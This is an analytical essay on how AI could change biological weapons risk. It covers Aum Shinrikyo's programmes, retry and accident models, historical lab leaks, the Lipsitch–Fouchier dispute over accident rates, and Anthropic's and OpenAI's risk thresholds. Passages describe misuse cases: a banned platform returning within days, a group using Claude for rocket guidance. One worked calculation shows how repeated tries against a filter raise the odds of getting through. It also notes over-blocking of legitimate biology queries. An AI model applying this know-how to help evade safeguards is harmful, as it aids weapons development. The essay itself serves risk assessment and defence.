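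Danzig and colleagues point out that the cult could quickly check the quality of its chemical products but never knew for certain what its biological programme had produced. That fits the idea that retries help much more with feedback. But the chemical programme also had better odds on each try, because the cult's chemist was unusually able and could learn most of what he needed from published papers, whereas the head of the biological programme had trained on viruses and was working with bacteria. A single comparison can't separate the effect of better feedback from the effect of better odds.

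Secrecy made both problems worse. A small inner circle did most of the important work, so the cult couldn't advertise for a specialist or ask an outsider why something had failed. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary from the think tank that published Danzig's study. When the chemist objected to a worse production method, a superior scolded him and the cult used it anyway. Keeping the circle small lowered the risk of detection, but also the chance that each try would work.

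An AI system might ease that trade-off, because it can offer a second opinion without adding a member who might reveal the plan. It could have helped the cult see that its liquid was worthless. It could also have given a wrong answer that sounded confident, like the models that misled beginners in the DNA task. If the cult had used a commercial system, the provider might have noticed what it was doing.

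The police were remarkably passive, but they still affected the programme. After three leaders were arrested over a land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. During a later biological attack, neighbours complained about the smell, the police took samples, and the cult stopped the attack. Nobody tested the samples until after the 1995 subway attack. h doesn't capture these scares well, because none of them ended the programme. They set it back several steps and delayed it by months or years.

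Fear of discovery had led the cult to destroy its purer nerve agent. In the last scare, when another raid seemed close, it hurriedly made a weaker batch and attacked the subway. Police pressure probably saved many lives that day by making the weapon worse, but it also helped bring the attack forward. A risk of detection that frightens an actor without stopping them can make an attack both weaker and sooner.

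People draw opposite lessons from Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. Asahara reportedly decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development*, emphasise that wealth couldn't make up for fantastical thinking and capricious leadership. Danzig and colleagues read the failures as a warning, because the group's chemical successes came after many failed attempts. The doctor believed that with a few more years, the group would have mass-produced the nerve agent.

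The biological record supports the sceptics. Several campaigns over about four years produced no clear sign of progress, as one would expect if the chance of success per try was close to zero. The chemical record shows that repeated attempts can succeed when that chance is merely low. AI matters here if it can raise a biological project's chance per try from close to zero to low.

### How many people would keep trying?

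Few groups have been as persistent as Aum. Bleek, writing after the 2011 study, knew of only two non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Two cases in roughly two decades are too few to establish a rate, since they are compatible with one such effort every three years or one every ninety.

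The biosecurity practitioners whom Olvera interviewed think the number is small partly because biological weapons are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a virus or decide when it will spread, and an attacker who vaccinates their own side reveals the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control. AI makes many of those alternatives easier too, so it doesn't necessarily make biological weapons more attractive by comparison. Someone who has failed repeatedly at a biological weapon can also switch to something simpler instead of trying again, as Aum did.

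Olvera accepts that this could change. Automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, and economic upheaval could leave more people with a grievance. Weapons that affected only some groups, if they ever became possible, would also suit more aims.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the people able to carry out a biological attack have usually been the least likely to want to, because they tend to be disciplined and have a career to lose. He adds that AI could give their abilities to angry people who lack them. He writes of the wish to kill as many people as possible that "it only has to materialize once", even if it is extremely rare.

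In an invented example, 10,000 people in a population of 100 million are able to carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing. The expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.01. If AI raises the number of able people to one million, and the newly able are as willing as the general population, at one in 100,000, the expected number rises to about 10. Of this thousandfold increase, a factor of 100 comes from the larger number of able people, and a factor of 10 comes from the newly able being more likely to be willing than those who were already able.

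It is unclear how strong that link is. Righetti assumes almost the reverse in his model, setting the attempt rate per person ten times higher among biology PhDs than among other science graduates. Both could be true if people rarely start projects they expect to fail, because experts could then make more attempts even though fewer of them want to kill anyone. In that case, AI that made unskilled people more confident could raise their attempt rate a lot, even if it didn't make them more competent. Aum also fits poorly with the idea that able people have too much to lose, since its leaders included a doctor, a physicist and a man who left Japan's space agency after a month to join.

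Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use an ability just because they have it. Biological weapons may infect the attacker, they don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and the work takes months of patience. He considers this flimsy protection, since motives can change and ideological terrorists have sometimes planned for years. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

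Olvera's practitioners and Amodei could both be right, because Olvera describes what most attackers would choose and Amodei's argument requires only one exception. In the example above, if only one willing person in ten had the patience to keep going, the expected number would fall from 10 to 1, which is still not very comforting. If only one in a thousand did, it would fall back to 0.01. So the disagreement depends on how many people are both malicious and persistent, and there is very little evidence about that.

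### The cases that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, found between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used the company's Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that had published evidence of such use from its own platform.

In the first case, a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models sent Claude a grant application. It was a proposal to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, with the work to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, which the company judged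 gave mainly clerical help. In the third, a newer model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how another family of viruses evades the immune system. The last two cases involved computer-aided toxin design, mostly described as medical research.

These users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant any harm. The same research could help make vaccines or medicines. A programme's intent may be unclear even to the people working in it, since the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers who thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

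The cases show that trained people in state-linked laboratories want this help badly enough to get around restrictions on access. They don't give an attempt rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, they cover one company's models, and nobody knows how many similar users it missed. When Anthropic reviewed a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. They also don't measure how much AI changed anyone's chance of passing a step.

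None of the five cases involved an untrained loner, the kind of person Amodei worries about most. This is only weak evidence that such people aren't trying, because someone who openly asks for help with a weapon is easy to block and makes a less interesting case study.

The same publication's section on conventional weapons describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and nobody knows whether the diagnosis was any good. But Aum's biologists lacked this kind of help diagnosing a failure, and most tests of uplift don't measure it because they score a plan or a finished task instead of the recovery from a failure.

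Anthropic banned the accounts it found in all these cases, but the operator of the platform in the first biological case was back within days. In the retry formula, such a ban is more like a failed try than like getting caught. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and a blocked user can try again. If the tries were independent, a hundred of them would give a 63% chance that at least one request gets through. If each blocked request carried a 5% chance of losing access for good, the chance of ever succeeding would be 17%. If it carried a 20% chance, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to 5%. Real tries aren't independent, since the same request will often meet the same refusal, but a filter still protects much better when a blocked request can lead to a permanent loss of access.

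## Can a failed attempt still cause harm?

An actor who retries until something works fails many times first, and some of those failures can hurt people. Chain models usually include only the damage from attempts that pass every step, so they leave this harm out even if the maker dies or a leak kills the neighbours. Righetti's headline estimate, for example, covers only deliberate releases that become epidemics.

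A fuller formula for expected harm is

N × [P × Hs + (1 − P) × a × Ha]

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and Hs is the harm from a success. The share of failed attempts that cause an accident is a, and the average harm from an accident is Ha.

Suppose 100 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success (P), and 1% of the failures cause an accident (all invented figures). The expected result is 0.1 successes and about one accident. If AI persuades three times as many people to try without making any of them more competent, P stays the same, but the expected result rises to 0.3 successes and about three accidents.

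With these numbers, accidents cause more than half of the expected harm if the average accident does more than about a tenth as much damage as a success. If it does exactly a tenth, ten times as many attempts would multiply the expected harm by ten, but a tenfold rise in P would multiply it by only 5.5, because the number of accidents would barely change. An analyst who ignores accidents will therefore underestimate the expected harm and overestimate the factor by which a rise in P increases it.

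### How far people get before they fail

Many failed attempts are harmless because the maker never has anything dangerous, as was probably the case in Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. The accident rate *a* therefore depends on how far failed attempts get. Suppose 5% of them reach a hazardous stage and a fifth of those cause an accident, so the accident rate is 1%. If AI help raises the share reaching that stage to 15%, but all of them still fail later, the accident rate rises to 3% and *P* stays the same.

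In the 2025 laboratory trial, too, people with AI tended to get further but were no more likely to finish. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task, and the AI group reached it more often in every task except producing the harmless virus. The extra progress was safe because the materials were low-risk. With dangerous materials, it could have caused more accidents without producing more successes, and this would show up in a chain model as no change in risk.

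An accident may injure only the maker, release something locally, or start an infection that spreads far beyond the site. An attack can also partly succeed, as Aum Shinrikyo's did on the Tokyo subway. An analyst can estimate the expected harm by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and adding the results.

A single average for Ha gives the same total but doesn't show where the harm comes from. In an invented set of 1,000 accidents, 900 kill only the maker, 99 kill ten people each, and one starts an epidemic that kills a million. The average is about 1,000 deaths per accident, but the epidemic causes 99.8% of the deaths. Someone who had seen a few hundred of these accidents, but not the epidemic, would probably estimate Ha at about two deaths.

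### Sverdlovsk and the importance of contagion

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced it to the facility by interviewing families and mapping where the victims had spent their days. Most victims had been in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, directly downwind of the facility, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

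Meselson and colleagues list 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The true toll may be higher, because the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) cites witnesses who put it at about 105, and traces the leak to a clogged filter that staff had removed and not replaced.

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was an accident. In a chain model of an attack, its harm would be zero, because the delivery step never began. But the leak did harm people, though only those it reached directly in a city of 1.2 million, because anthrax doesn't normally pass from one person to another. Meselson and colleagues found no sign that it had.

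With a contagious disease, the harm can keep growing. If each infected person infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one infection leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) infections in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance or because people contain it, but otherwise it can grow until too few people remain susceptible to sustain it.

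| Accident | Spreads between people? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | At least 66 deaths |
| *Brucella* bacteria from a vaccine plant, Lanzhou, 2019 | Very rarely | 10,528 infections, no reported deaths |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Yes | 11 cases, one death |
| Influenza, 1977 | Yes, easily | Millions of infections worldwide |

The 1977 influenza strain closely resembled strains from around 1950, and Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory accident. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) consider it nearly certain that human action reintroduced the virus, but they say a vaccine trial, a laboratory escape or even a deliberate release could explain it. The illness was mostly mild, partly because many older people already had some immunity.

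Accidental releases of contagious pathogens don't always cause epidemics. Dhawan and colleagues count six escapes of the SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in 2003 and 2004, and the worst, in Beijing, ended after three generations of infection. But stopping an outbreak can take enormous effort. According to Manheim and Lewis, a Soviet weapons test in 1971 infected people on a passing ship with smallpox, and they carried it ashore. The authorities quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated more than 50,000.

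If the weapon isn't contagious, the harm from an accident (Ha) may be tiny compared with the harm from a success (Hs). Suppose an accident kills one person and a success kills 100,000. In the example with 100 attempts, accidents would cause about one expected death and successes 10,000. For a highly contagious virus, an accidental infection could start the same epidemic that an attacker wanted. If each accidental infection had a 5% chance of doing so, accidents would cause half as much expected harm as successes. At 60%, they would cause six times as much as successes.

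Those percentages are the low and high ends of a published range for influenza in professional laboratories. An amateur's unfinished product might spread much less easily, or not at all.

### What professional laboratories report

Manheim and Lewis collected 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016 in which people or animals were or could have been exposed to especially dangerous pathogens. Most were accidents during research. They call the list a lower bound, and a review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. In Belgium, where only three laboratory infections were publicly known, an anonymous survey covering five years found another 74 to 95.

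Most laboratory exposures are harmless. Manheim and Lewis report that US laboratories record hundreds of "possible release" events a year involving the most tightly regulated pathogens, and only about 1% lead to an infection. In Canada, where reporting is mandatory, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* lists 67 pathogens and toxins involved in that year's exposures, but only three confirmed infections.

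Near misses can happen on a very large scale. In 2004 and 2005, a company mistakenly put a pandemic influenza strain from 1957 into test kits that went to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world, though nobody is known to have caught it.

Lists of outbreaks show much more harm. Of the 70 laboratory leaks that Dhawan and colleagues found, 56 caused infections in the community and 29 caused deaths. Leaks that hurt nobody are much less likely to be listed, so these figures overstate how often leaks cause harm.

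The old US biological weapons programme may be a closer comparison for people who work without modern safety equipment. Manheim and Lewis cite a review of its records that found 423 infections and three worker deaths between 1943 and 1969. But these totals cover decades of work, so they don't give a rate per attempt.

### The dispute over accident rates

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more contagious or more harmful. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They took a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, based on four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of US work, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a highly transmissible influenza virus would spread around the world.

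The article estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. It gives the death toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but its inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million. The estimate of 2,000 expected deaths also requires the 17 million figure.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this kind of research, thought the risk was negligible. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the infections in the US data involved a virus. He then lowered his estimate of the risk further to account for airtight cabinets, experienced staff, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine.

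| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per laboratory per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. They differ by a factor of roughly 2,000 in the chance of an infection and 20,000 in the chance that it spreads. Most of the second factor comes from assuming that vaccines and drugs make an infected worker a hundred times less infectious and that quarantine cuts the risk another hundredfold.

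Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called several of these factors arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make a worker only five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They also pointed out that the rate of viral infections isn't necessarily zero just because none were seen in 2,044 laboratory-years. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3 / 2,044, or 0.15% a year, close to their original 0.2%.

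Fouchier's safeguards may also fail together. Quarantine works only if somebody knows about the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory believing it was harmless. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could cut the risk of spread by at most a factor of ten, not a hundred.

Fouchier's estimate of one in 33 billion also depends on his whole argument being right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. His laboratory may well be much safer than average, but his calculation can't show that the risk is that low. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is based more closely on data, though it could be far too high for a laboratory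 with his precautions.

### Why amateurs could be more or less dangerous

Fouchier lists precautions that an amateur working in secret would probably lack. His staff work in pairs, alarms warn them about faulty equipment, and specialists decide what to do after an exposure. When a US researcher died of plague in 2009, 92 colleagues and other contacts received preventive antibiotics, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. An amateur who fell ill might hide it or avoid hospital, so other people might not get treatment in time.

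Professionals work with dangerous organisms for years, while most amateurs would never produce one. Those who did might have only a small amount for a few weeks, with nobody else in the room.

A rough calculation shows how these differences could offset each other. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite records from one US institute that imply about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. Suppose an amateur is ten times as likely as those workers to become infected and handles dangerous material for six months. The chance of infection would be about 5%. If only one failed attempt in twenty reached the point of handling such material, *a* would be 0.25%, a quarter of the value in the opening example. The tenfold, six-month and one-in-twenty figures are invented, and changing any of them could easily put *a* above 1%.

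Better records of past attempts might not show how often failed attempts cause harm. Secret projects that fail harmlessly usually stay secret, so accidents make up a larger share of the known cases than of all cases. But governments and individuals also hide accidents or blame them on something else, as Soviet officials did after Sverdlovsk, which lowers that share.

### Does AI make accidents more or less likely?

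AI could cause more accidents by persuading unskilled people to try, or by helping them reach a hazardous stage that they can't handle. It could also give them confident but wrong advice about safety, as it did about materials in the trial's DNA task. But it could warn people about dangers they would otherwise miss, or persuade them to stop. If AI tripled the number of attempts, it would have to cut accidents per attempt by two thirds to keep the total number of accidents the same.

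Righetti's inputs imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year without AI. If 1% of these caused an accident (again an invented rate), there would be one accident about every 38 years, or about 16 for each deliberate epidemic. If more than one in 16 accidents led to an epidemic, accidents would start more epidemics than attackers would. In his AI scenario, attempts roughly double, so accidents would too. But deliberate epidemics become seven times as likely, so accidents would account for a smaller share of the harm even though there would be more of them.

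Safety advice can also raise P, because someone trying to cause an epidemic is more likely to finish if they avoid getting infected.

There is very little direct evidence about which effect is larger. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests language models on laboratory safety, and *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether AI can recognise laboratory hazards and plan around them. *LABSHIELD* notes that these hazards, such as transparent glassware, are common and often hard to see. A high score on either test wouldn't show that people who use AI have fewer accidents.

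The 2025 trial can't fill this gap, because its participants had all completed biosafety training and worked in a proper laboratory. Researchers could run a similar trial with harmless materials and count spills, contamination and skipped precautions among people with and without AI. However, people working in secret would probably take less care than volunteers who know they are being watched.

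## How do companies and governments act on step-by-step evidence?

AI companies have to decide how to release each new model when they have test results for only a few steps of an attack. Anthropic has published a lot about how it makes these decisions, and one from May 2025 shows how much judgement they require.

### A threshold of five

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), participants were split into groups of 8 to 10. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

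Anthropic had set its threshold for significant risk at a ratio of 5. It judged 2.53 low enough to keep the risk acceptable, but too high to rule out that the model needed stronger protections. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell where the threshold came from. The threshold also looks odd next to the scores, because five times 25% is 125%. Unless the marking scale went above 100%, even perfect plans would have fallen short.

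A company could set an uplift threshold by dividing the largest risk it would accept by the baseline risk without AI. Suppose it would accept a 0.3% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic (an invented limit), and the whole risk rises in proportion to uplift. With Righetti's central baseline of 0.15%, the largest acceptable uplift is twofold. It is fifteenfold at the bottom of his range, 0.02%. At the top, 1.4%, the risk is already too high without AI. So a fivefold threshold could be far too strict or far too lax, depending on the baseline, which nobody knows well.

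The measured ratio is also uncertain because the groups were small. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored 65% instead of 25%, the ratio would have fallen from 2.53 to about 2.1.

Anthropic released the model with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include filters that block a narrow class of requests about weapons. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic (2025) called this a precaution. The company had not shown that Claude could help someone with a basic science background build a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule that out.

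### Plan scores and success rates

As with the accuracy scores that Walsh used, 2.53 times the marks doesn't mean 2.53 times the chance of success.

The measured ratio of 2.53 between the two groups' average scores is compatible with a large increase in the chance of a fully correct plan, or with no increase at all. Suppose a plan has ten parts that must all be right, and each group's average score is its chance of getting any one part right, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct plan would then be about one in a million without Claude and 1% with it, a ten-thousandfold increase. But if everyone in both groups makes the same fatal mistake in one part, no plan works in either group, despite the higher scores with Claude.

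Anthropic also counted critical failures, meaning mistakes that would make a plan fail. People with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them. This count is easier to use in a chain model. If critical failures occur independently and average k per plan, the chance that a plan has none is e⁻ᵏ. Cutting the average from six to four (invented figures) would raise that chance about sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%, though a typical plan would still contain four critical failures. Real mistakes probably cluster in careless planners' work, which would make the increase smaller.

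A plan with no mistakes can still fail in the laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledges that written trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. In 2024 it ran a small pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. That interpretation looks weaker now, because only about 6% of the beginners in the much larger 2025 trial finished its harder set of tasks.

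None of this measures the odds of an attack, but waiting for better evidence is also risky. Companies were already selling newer models when the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out. Nobody can ethically test the whole chain with a real weapon, so a company that waited to see the whole chain succeed before acting might first see it in an actual attack.

The case for acting early doesn't require much confidence that the danger is real. Righetti's published figures imply that AI would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year in his scenario. If a company thought there was a 10% chance that its model posed this added risk, and its safeguards would prevent half of the added deaths (both numbers are invented for illustration), the safeguards would prevent 600 expected deaths a year.

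But similar reasoning could justify blocking almost any question about biology. Suppose, again with invented rates, that one request in a million is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a thousand. The filter then blocks about a thousand legitimate requests for every malicious one submitted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, while still blocking sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology.

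### What Anthropic measures now

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons remain, and Anthropic defines them in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

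A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new ones. Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold during the year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Its 2025 equivalent concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes.

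| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model did alone | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions that include images | 58%; experts averaged 22% |
| Biology experts' rating of uplift, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2: saves an expert meaningful time |
| Chemistry experts' rating on the same scale | Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert; a third gave it 0 |
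| Threat designs by Anthropic's own science fellows | Marginally feasible, with significant gaps |

In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. AI seems to have made up for most of the generalists' missing expertise, although the task was written and only five teams took part.

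The most useful findings for a chain model are the mistakes testers found, which included numbers that were wrong by a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and optimistic plans that the AI revised as soon as somebody challenged them. People who didn't know how to challenge the advice caught fewer of the errors and carried them forward.

Suppose a project involves ten decisions and the model gets each one wrong 20% of the time. An expert who catches 90% of the errors makes all ten decisions correctly 82% of the time, while a beginner who catches 10% does so only 14% of the time. These invented figures show how the same advice can help a trained person much more. They are consistent with the 2025 trial by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which beginners followed wrong advice about materials.

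Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it couldn't be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2, because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only experts would notice. Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2.

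In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, and 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saves a great deal of time, but writing a plan in two days instead of three weeks doesn't make it more likely to work.

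Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders don't know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That worry seems justified, because if poor judgement is the bottleneck, a model that fixed it could become much more dangerous while its other scores barely moved. The decision on Mythos 5.1 also relied on few people, with only three experts covering chemical weapons.

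### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has two similar levels. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can run equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 doesn't mention this capability.

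When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for "High" anyway. Both companies have therefore added protections because they couldn't rule out a danger they hadn't measured.

Some of OpenAI's newer tests have no threshold. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Turner quotes, describes a test on a simulated laboratory workflow, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know what result would be concerning. Another new test measures whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas out of the model with simple, open-ended prompts, and found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Anthropic's testers reported a similar weakness in Claude.

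It makes sense to try a test before setting its threshold, because a number chosen too early may be meaningless, as the threshold of 5 may have been. But until OpenAI sets one, outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to act differently.

### Testing the whole chain

Both companies define their thresholds by the final outcome, a person making a weapon, but they test only parts of the chain that leads to it. That gap is a good reason to analyze the whole chain, as Peppin and colleagues called for in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

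Researchers could study the whole chain without making a weapon by giving one team a harmless project that runs from the first plan to a finished product. A mistake in the plan would then cause trouble later, as it would for an attacker. The 2025 laboratory trial came close, but participants did its tasks separately. Analysts would still have to estimate the steps that nobody can test, such as delivery, but they could report those estimates alongside the measured results and show how much the overall result depends on each.

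Companies can't do all of this alone, because their tests don't measure the attempt rate. Anthropic says that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions, and it has shared models with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain before release. A sensible approach would be for companies to measure uplift at the steps they can test and for governments to estimate the attempt rate and detection risk.

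A full account of the chain would also show attackers where it is weakest. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports, and OpenAI withheld the details of its test with the pandemic experts. Outside reviewers could check the companies' conclusions against the unpublished evidence without making it public, but Anthropic disclosed no such review of its decision on Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons.

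### When an extra barrier multiplies the risk

Defenders can use the product rule too. Three barriers that each let through 10% of attempts would together let through 0.1%, but only if the barriers fail independently and attackers can't retry or avoid them.

| Three barriers that each let through 10% | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one try at each | 0.1% |
| Independent, with five tries at each | 6.9% |
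| The same 10% of attackers get past every barrier | 10% |
| One attacker in five avoids all three | 20.1% |

The last row is the most discouraging, because even perfect barriers would leave the total at 20%.

DNA synthesis screening, for example, adds a barrier at the acquisition step, where a chatbot's advice can't replace the physical material. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

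The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. That would be weaker than a law covering every supplier. In the commentary *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) warned in September that gaps remained in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research.

Suppose suppliers that screen receive 80% of dangerous orders and miss 10% of those, while the other suppliers check nothing. Then 28% of dangerous orders get through. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers that only to 20.8%, but extending the existing screening to 95% of orders lowers it to 14.5%. With these invented figures, wider coverage helps more than better software. Its advantage would be even larger if attackers looked for suppliers that didn't screen, because more accurate screening at the others would then hardly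 affect them.

AI companies also describe their protections as layers. For its most capable models, Anthropic combines real-time filters, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting ways past the filters, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model. It also sells two versions of its strongest model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

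These layers support each other, since monitoring and bans make it riskier to retry a blocked request. But an attacker who uses another company's model avoids all of Anthropic's layers at once, so multiplying the layers' failure rates would overstate the protection. DNA screening is more independent, because it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

A barrier's failure rate can also change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) introduces regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which probably helped biologists. Because a model's behavior can shift like this, a failure rate measured at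 release may be out of date a few months later, and a risk estimate that relies on it needs fresh tests.

Early-warning systems, protective equipment and vaccines reduce the harm from an outbreak, while the barriers above all reduce the chance that someone causes one. An attacker can't avoid them by changing supplier or AI model. If they halved the deaths from every outbreak, they would halve the expected deaths from deliberate epidemics, whatever the odds at each step, and from accidental ones too.
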